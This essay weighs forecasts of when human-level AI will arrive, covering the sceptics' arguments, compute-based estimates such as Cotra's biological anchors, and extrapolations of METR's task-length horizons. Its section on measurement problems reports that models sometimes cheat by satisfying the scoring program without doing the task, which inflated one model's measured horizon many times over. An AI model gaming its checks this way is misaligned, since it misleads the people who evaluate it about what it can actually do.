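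His grade for driverless taxis is the most doubtful. In 2018 he wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo offered something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He created a new grade, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the forecast wrong. The grade is for developments that look like what he said would take longer but differ from what people expected.

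He says in his defence that he was answering specific promises. Companies said the cars would drive themselves, and these cars need remote staff. He makes the same case about flying cars, a term that used to mean vehicles that could both drive and fly and now mostly means electric helicopters. He had also warned in 2018 that people would claim that things he had predicted for later had already happened. His defence is convincing for flying cars, because the 2018 post defined them as vehicles that can go anywhere a car can. It is less convincing for taxis, because that entry does not mention remote helpers.

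In the house-cleaning post he relaxes the rule for another forecast, that fifty large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services with remote operators, which makes the forecast easier to disprove, but he still expects to be right. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and aimed for ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. But if remote operators are acceptable for that forecast, his only remaining defense of the 2032 forecast is that Waymo decides where to stop and rarely drops him right at his house. An independent judge would probably mark the 2032 forecast wrong.

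Even so, Brooks did better than the people he was arguing with, and a "no earlier than" date is informative when many others are promising an earlier one. He keeps a chart of twenty predictions that executives made about self-driving cars by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. Readers in 2018 also took offence at his forecast that electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

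The strongest recent evidence against him comes from software. In January 2025 he wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Both jobs still exist, so he has been right so far. But within a year he was praising the rapid progress of coding assistants, which he called a narrow field, and by August 2026 AI systems were settling old mathematical conjectures. In 2018 he predicted that progress would come as "point solutions" for a long time. That fits robots much better than it fits a single model that programs, translates and does mathematics.

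### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks. He accepts deep learning but objects to learning mainly from text. He points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain roughly 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. The child has used this data to learn how objects move and fall, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of that knowledge.

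He wants machines to learn a "world model", which predicts what will happen next in a scene and what would happen if the machine acted. His designs learn a compressed description of the scene and predict how that description will change, rather than predicting every pixel. The machine can then compare possible actions before choosing one. In 2025 his group at Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then make robot arms pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result was encouraging, but the tasks were simple.

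LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long answers because errors accumulate with each word. If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, a 10,000-word answer will almost never be right. The arithmetic is correct, but newer models can notice a mistake and go back. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that their language models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by writing long proofs in ordinary prose.

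One of LeCun's examples failed even earlier. He said in a 2022 interview that no text explains that pushing a table also moves the things on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. When people bring up the successes of language models, LeCun tends to point to what AI can't do in the physical world, as he did when he told Musk that no car can yet drive itself everywhere. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice, while car companies have vastly more data. This gap is real, and success at mathematical proofs does not close it. But it supports a narrower claim than he usually makes, because a system could do most intellectual work without being able to drive.

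Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks human-like AI will need symbolic rules as well as neural networks. He argues that a neural network does well on cases like those in its training data but becomes unreliable on less similar ones, whereas a rule in algebra or a computer program works for any number. He wants "neurosymbolic" systems that combine the two approaches. As evidence, he emphasized *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Apple researchers, in which models that reason step by step failed at a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi when it had more than a handful of disks. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* disks, and a few lines of code can produce it for any *n*. Critics replied that 15 disks need 32,767 moves, more than some of the models had room to write out, and that the same models could easily have written the code.

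In July 2025 Marcus argued that models had vindicated neurosymbolic AI by doing better when they could write and run code. He has a point, since running code is symbolic computation. But he had spent years telling companies that they needed a different kind of system, and they instead gave tools to the language models they already had. The Olympiad results also fit his argument poorly, because OpenAI said that its model had used no tools.

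Marcus usually responds to impressive results by questioning their reliability, and for the same reason he objects to measures that count a task once a model can do it half the time. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) graded seven predictions he had made about GPT-4 in December 2022, before its release, and found that they had largely held for every model of 2024. Most were that the models would keep making things up and reasoning unreliably. The seventh, which he listed as still pending, is the one that matters for 2050. He predicted that language models would be only a part of general AI, which would also need built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning. Nobody can check this until general AI exists, and by then people may disagree about what counts as a language model.

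The sceptics disagree about which discovery is missing. LeCun thinks AI needs world models, while Marcus thinks it needs symbols. Brooks suspects that the problem lies in the artificial neurons, and complains that people who talk about world models all mean something different by them. He also thinks that today's robot training ignores the forces and inertia that come with having a body. They could all be right, in which case human-like AI is probably a long way off. But if there were strong evidence for any one of these gaps, there would probably be more agreement about it.

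### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a cautious forecast that does not depend on any missing discovery. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the slower work of building useful products, and the time people and organisations need to change how they work. They expect changes in how people work to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

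One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer had reported good results, but researchers who checked it against hospital records found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and raised many false alarms. After a failure like this, hospitals and regulators ask for more testing, which takes time however good the next model is.

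Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the obvious evidence against their view, the rapid adoption of ChatGPT, by arguing that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people rely on a product. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Programmers are a harder case. Over 2025 and 2026, many of them went from asking AI for snippets to handing it whole tasks, which changed how their profession works in much less than a decade. The essay's argument allows for this, because programmers can test code before they use it and easily undo most mistakes. Much of the forecast depends on whether other office work is more like programming or more like hospital care. An accountant can check a spreadsheet quickly, but an error in a tax return may go unnoticed for years.

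Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AGI would be a sudden turning point, and expect people to keep control of important decisions while much of their work shifts to supervising AI. If they are right only that adoption will be slow, AI could match people at almost any intellectual task in 2035 and hospitals could still be running trials of it in 2050.

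## The view that more computing power will bring strong AI before 2050

Brooks, LeCun and Marcus think AI lacks some important idea. Other forecasters think computing power matters more than ideas. If a human-like machine needs about as much computing power as a brain, and computing power keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate, they can estimate when such a machine will be affordable.

### From the retina to a date

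In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a speed of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots already had programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions per point each time, so matching the retina took about 1,000 MIPS. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

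Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Kasparov, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction.

He then reasoned that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At that rate, $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

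The hardware part of this forecast was fairly accurate. Grace (2015) found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, while Moravec's projection implied about $1. Graphics cards that sell for around $1,000 now reach roughly the speed he specified, but nobody can use one to create an artificial person. His 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 failed in the same way, although he got the processing power almost exactly right, according to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec*.

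His sum covers the computing power needed to run a mind, but not the far greater amount needed to train one. He also assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human when real humans cost so much less. Companies now spend much more than that on training a single model, because they can copy it for millions of users. In the same paper, Moravec wrote that large computers at the factory would do the learning and cheap robots would get copies of the result, but he did not use this in working out his date.

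Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses the same price curve. In remarks collected under the title *Ray Kurzweil*, he says a dollar buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as it did in 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. In 1999 he extended the curve to predict that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Several hundred experts discussed the prediction at a Stanford conference in 2000, and he recalls that about 80% of them agreed it would happen but thought it would take a hundred years.

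Ray Kurzweil has kept his forecast of AGI by 2029. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he says that 2029 is starting to look conservative. On a podcast summarised in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he disagreed with Musk's date of 2026 and said that people would not yet be convinced by then. He also predicts what he calls the singularity for 2045. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he told an audience at MIT in October 2025 that people would have fully merged with AI by 2045 and that their intelligence would expand a millionfold. The price of computing is very little help in judging this second forecast, which requires a way to connect brains to computers as well as cheap chips.

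Experts find a forecast of 2029 much less strange than they did in 2000. But a forecast based on falling hardware prices can give a fairly stable date even if its estimate of the brain's computing power is poor. When prices halve every 18 months, a tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by only five years. The date depends much more on what the forecaster thinks must happen after the hardware becomes affordable, and Kurzweil and Moravec thought little else had to happen.

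### Cotra's six anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy starts from training instead. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she explained that she uses this date as a proxy for when such a model will arrive, though it could arrive sooner or later.

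Cotra measured training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. She estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post explaining her report. But there are several ways to count the computation that "trained" a brain. Cotra used six, called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from an Epoch AI explainer and assume the algorithms of 2020.

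| Anchor | What determines the training needed | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
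| Long horizon | A brain-like network that gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% is for the possibility that even the largest of these is far too small.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²⁴ in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. Google used more than this in 2022 to train PaLM, a language model that was clearly not transformative. Cotra's median is much higher than 10²⁴, partly because machines engineers build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

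For the three "horizon" anchors and the genome anchor, the calculation is roughly

*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *C* is the training compute and *F* is the computation the model does in the time it takes to process one second's worth of human experience. *D* is the number of examples the model must learn from. It depends on the number of parameters *N*, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and Cotra assumed that it grows as *N*^0.8.

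*H* is the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience the model needs before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. Feedback on predicting the next word comes in about a second, but feedback on a decision about running a company might take months. (METR's time horizon is a different measure, the length of task a finished model can do.) *H* could be anything from a second to a billion seconds, and since it multiplies everything else, it was the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

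Cotra then estimated when somebody could afford this much computation. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that varies by anchor. Spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With American GDP growing at 3% a year, spending would reach 1% in about 2042.

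Cheaper chips therefore give about 1.3 times as much computation each year, larger budgets 1.4 times and better algorithms 1.3 times. Together, they multiply computation by about 2.5 each year until the budgets reach their limit. Cotra combined this growth with the anchors and estimated a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise.

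She thought the model gave early dates too much probability, because regulation or an unforeseen obstacle could cause delays, and late dates too little, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky concludes only that, if models keep growing at the report's rates, developers will probably be able to afford the computing power required by even some of its most demanding anchors this century. This claim is much easier to defend than a median of 2050, but because it covers the whole century, it is much less useful for forecasting what will happen by 2050.

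### What Cotra changed, and what she got wrong

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to an earlier date, about 2040. She raised the probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 to about 60%. She did this mainly because she now thought a transformative model would only have to automate most of the work of AI research, whereas she had earlier pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She reasoned that AI researchers made of software could quickly build the remaining abilities. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they could make ten years of progress in one year.

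This also made the shorter horizons more plausible, because a programmer can test most code within minutes. But progress in AI also depends on experiments, which need chips, so ten times as much research labour would not give ten times the progress if the number of chips stayed the same. Cotra also changed her forecast because progress in deep learning had not stalled and because computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she assumed, a difference of about two and a half years at her growth rate. Still, part of the ten-year change came from asking about a machine that would be easier to build.

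In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander examined which of Cotra's inputs had been wrong, using John Crox's 2025 report card on a similar model that the researcher Tom Davidson had published in 2023. Davidson's model adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Crox compared both models with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025. Cotra, who made her forecast before the AI boom, had been close on spending and chip prices. But algorithms had improved about threefold a year, and she had expected 1.3-fold. Including longer training runs, which both models ignored, the combined growth from all these factors was 10.7-fold a year.

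Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, the best of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not directly improve the efficiency of a model that did not yet exist. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019.

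One commenter on Alexander's post suspected that social pressure had set the 2050 date, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer reasonable. The commenter noted that her 2022 revision had moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although she attributed it mostly to thinking and talking rather than to new events. Alexander replied that the study she drew on was the only relevant one at the time. The arithmetic mostly supports him. A halving every 16 months is growth of 1.7 times a year, so most of the gap would have remained even if she had used the study's figure unchanged.

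Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043 when it uses the measured growth rates, but those rates explain only part of the change. By Crox's own account, they moved full automation of the economy only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which he admits is hard to base on data.

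Some forecasters accept much of the arithmetic but reject its conclusion. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated several of the inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that, with their estimates, her model gives a chance of about 35% that transformative AI will arrive by 2070. When asked directly, the same group gave a median of 3.75%. They evidently thought that computing power alone would not be enough, as Brooks and LeCun do. However, their forecast of the most expensive training run by 2024 was already wrong when the comparison was published.

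Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the method for the opposite reason. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected somebody to find a better approach long before developers could afford the expensive one. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect strong AI earlier than 2050.

### How much the growth rate matters

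Suppose strong AI takes 10³⁵ FLOP to train, which is near the middle of Cotra's weighted anchors. As of September 2025, the largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10³⁵ means growing 200 million times. If the largest run grows *g* times a year, the number of years is

*t* = log(2 × 10⁸) / log(*g*)

This takes about 12 years with fivefold annual growth and about 28 with annual doubling, so the date moves from 2037 to 2053 for the same machine and starting point.

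Better algorithms shorten both waits. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines "effective compute" as physical compute multiplied by software quality, so one FLOP with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software. In the formula, the yearly gain from algorithms multiplies *g*.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Physical compute doubles each year | Physical compute grows fivefold each year |
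|---|---|---|
| None | 28 years (2053) | 12 years (2037) |
| 1.3 times, as Cotra assumed | 20 years (2045) | 10 years (2035) |
| 3 times, as later measured | 11 years (2036) | 7 years (2032) |

The table uses 10³⁵ as the requirement with 2025 algorithms, but Cotra's anchors are for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the requirement would have fallen to about 4 × 10³² by 2025, and the fastest case in the table would reach it in 2030.

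Fast growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. If the true requirement is 10³⁷ FLOP rather than 10³⁵, strong AI arrives less than two years later in the fastest case and nearly seven years later in the slowest. Even a very large overestimate of the brain's computing power therefore changes the forecast little, as long as the growth continues. But growth can't make up for a wrong anchor if the algorithms that reduce the computing power needed to train chatbots don't help with whatever strong AI still lacks.

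### How long the growth can last

The recent growth in computing power has depended on spending that cannot keep rising at this pace. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital that year, 77% more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans again in July. At 77% a year, the four firms' spending would pass today's gross world product, roughly $120 trillion, in about nine years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and this spending is increasing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would also pass today's gross world product in about six years.

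So growth in spending must slow well before 2050, probably by the early 2030s. Cotra had already accounted for this in her model by limiting spending to 1% of GDP. Her median does not depend on fivefold growth for 25 years, so the impossibility of such growth is not a good reason to reject every compute-based forecast.

If investors lose confidence, growth in computing power could slow much sooner. In the same comment thread, Alexander guessed that a collapse of investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy its rivals' data centres cheaply and carry on. He thought the delay might be two or three years if Chinese developers had to take over. A reader pointed out that chip makers would also stop building new factories. The world would then add about the same amount of computing power every year, which is much slower growth than repeated doubling.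 The reader's argument is stronger over twenty years, although Alexander may well be right about the first two.

AI computing capacity is already growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts its growth at 2.6 times a year. Training runs can temporarily grow faster than the supply of chips by using a larger share of it. But if the largest run uses 5% of the world's AI chips today and grows fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.6 times, it will need the whole supply in under five years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the supply. If the training run in the example grew 2.6 times a year from the start, with no help from better algorithms, it would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in 2045.

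Electricity sets a similar limit. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, draws a little under one gigawatt, and the world uses about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity on average. If computing power at the largest site grew fivefold a year and chips became 40% more efficient each year, the site would need the whole world's supply in six or seven years. Developers can spread a training run over several sites or let it last longer, but a ten-year run would be of little use.

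Some of Cotra's readers worried more about running out of data. A commenter on her 2022 update compared the 22 trillion examples that her median model would need with a blogger's estimate that there were 3.2 trillion tokens of public text (a token is a word or a piece of one). That estimate was much too low. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

The commenter was right that the data requirement had gone up. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that training is most efficient when data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, *N*, whereas Cotra had assumed *N*^0.8. A model with ten times as many parameters then needs ten times as much data instead of 6.3 times, and about 100 times as much computation instead of 63 times. Audio, video and practice tasks can add to the supply of text. But for the long-horizon anchor, each example is months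 or years of experience, and the internet has very few records of a person's work over a year and its results. If strong AI needs that kind of training, data could easily run short before chips do.

Developers can also choose to pause training. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that in August 2026 it paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards. Epoch AI was publishing tests of GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, so these pauses do not seem to have held the company up for long. A two-month pause delays the dates in the table by about two months if growth then resumes at the old rate, or by less if chips accumulate in the meantime. Slowing from fivefold growth to doubling delays the dates by about 16 years.

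A government could impose a slowdown of that kind. Another commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that her model leaves out regulation, although chip factories cost billions and are easy for states to control. If rules delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that assumed no such rules would look wrong. Others in the thread expected governments to act too late or to turn the question into a party-political fight. Cotra had said she was not modelling outside events of this sort, so strictly her forecast applies only if none occur.

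The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", he wrote in a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. In those essays he argues that many recent gains came from giving models more practice on tasks with checkable answers and letting them compute for longer before answering, both of which were cheap to increase at first. When practice was 1% of the cost of training, a company could increase it tenfold with little effect on the total. Once practice is half the cost, a tenfold increase makes the total more than five times as large. Computing for longer adds to the cost of answering every question.

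One reply is that the cost of answering is falling too. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than their raw computing power. Algorithms may also keep improving after budgets level off, though a shortage of chips could slow this too, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments. One of Alexander's readers made a more general reply: people who predict the end of a trend have a worse record than people who predict that it will continue, even though every trend ends. Ord named a year, so his prediction can soon be checked.

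The largest training run could still reach 10³⁵ FLOP before 2050 even if growth in computing power slowed. Suppose the computing power used in the largest run grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030 and then doubles each year. With no gains from algorithms, it reaches 10³⁵ FLOP in 2046. If algorithms also improve threefold a year until the end of 2030 and 1.3 times a year after that, it reaches the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP in about 2036. The forecast date for strong AI would move past 2050 only if the slowdown came within a few years and affected algorithms as well as chips, or if strong AI needed far more than 10³⁵ FLOP.

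## The view that lengthening tasks point to strong AI within years

Many people who expect strong AI within years start by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every seven months or faster since 2019. If that continues, models will complete year-long tasks by about 2030.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The shortest tasks take seconds. One of the longer tasks, described on the programming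 blog emptysqua.re, is making a Python program run faster on a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

An AI agent then attempts each task about six times, and a program checks the results. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

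The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives METR's estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists several of them in rounded form.

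| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 to 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95% interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (95% interval: 8.5 to 55) |

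The measured growth rate depends on the start date. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months among models released since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure comes from the shortest period and the noisiest estimates, and METR later corrected a statistical mistake that had made some recent horizons too long. The table implies a doubling every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

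On 20 November 2026, METR published a further measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that METR found GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

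### From a work week to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. If the horizon is *h* hours now and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 2,000 hours after

*d* × log₂(2,000/*h*)

months. That is about seven doublings from 16 hours and between five and six from a 40-hour week.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours in April 2026 | From 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
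| 89 days | end of 2027 | early 2028 |
| 4 months | mid-2028 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | spring 2030 | end of 2029 |
| 2 years | 2040 | 2038 |
| Slowest that gets there by the start of 2050 | 3.4 years | 4.1 years |

The forecast depends much less on the current horizon than on how fast it doubles. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at four months each. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 2050 only if the doubling time became nearly six times the longest METR has measured. Growth in spending on computing must slow within several years, but at the measured rates the horizon would reach 2,000 hours by about then.

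The calculations assume that growth stays exponential. METR tried linear and hyperbolic curves on its early data, and they fit worse than an exponential. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowing yet and tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings on task length. That is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the data cannot rule one out at, say, 500 hours.

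A 2,000-hour horizon would still fall short of strong AI. METR counts something as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task. Nobody has a stock of year-long tasks to test models on, and timing three people on one of them would take three years of paid work. METR also times people who are new to each project, so someone who knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

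Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that METR's study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That was a fair reading of a seven-month doubling time, but a doubling time of 3.6 months makes those forecasts harder to dismiss.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that we can't say AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. No measure of AI has this property, so going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Some forecasters expect the later doublings to be easier, since a person who can run a six-month project can probably run a year-long one. If the first doubling took four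 months and each one after it took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months and the horizon would become infinite after 40. We can't determine from the measurements so far which of these assumptions to use.

Extending the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index also gives no date for strong AI, because nobody knows what strong AI would score. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. Since 2024 it has grown by 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. This rise is still useful evidence that the recent gains go beyond METR's own tasks.

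### What could be wrong with the measurements

METR has few very long tasks and has only guessed how long many of them would take people, which makes long horizons hard to measure. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who made the Biological Anchors forecast and now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She also warned against taking that number literally, since the model had solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that the test could barely set an upper limit on its horizon. Her colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

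If the November figure of about a work week is right, the result was near the top of her range. Researchers using a different test, which measures the length of tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, also found that they had been too cautious. They had forecast a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model at 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, although that test, too, had few tasks left that Astra couldn't do.

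Cheating can change an estimate even more than a shortage of tasks can. Models sometimes find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, so METR checks suspicious runs by hand. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if such runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The lower figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating.

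METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which was 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. It notes that the two have grown at similar rates, so requiring 80% reliability delays each date by a fixed amount, here 3.4 doublings or about 14 months.

The same arithmetic gives a longer delay for 99% reliability. If the fitted curve held that far, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. If later models have equally gradual curves, Claude Mythos Preview is about 18 doublings short of a 99% horizon of 2,000 hours. Models would reach that horizon in mid-2032 if each doubling took four months, or at the end of 2036 if each took seven. They would reach it after 2050 if the doubling time rose above about 15 months, a much less extreme slowdown than a doubling time of 3.4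 years.

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that programs can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a little over two years, provided that the field improves at the same rate. That assumption is weak because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct.

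OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, an agent that succeeds about half the time on three-hour tasks is still more than a year from doing as well on tasks that take a work week. Success also depended on the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

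In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy investor and writer Ramez Naam argues that figures like these discredit the extrapolations. He says the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. The success rates above are less discouraging, since by October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could manage at that success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Agents' performance on real work seems to be well behind their performance on the test, but whether the gap is widening depends on the success rate chosen.

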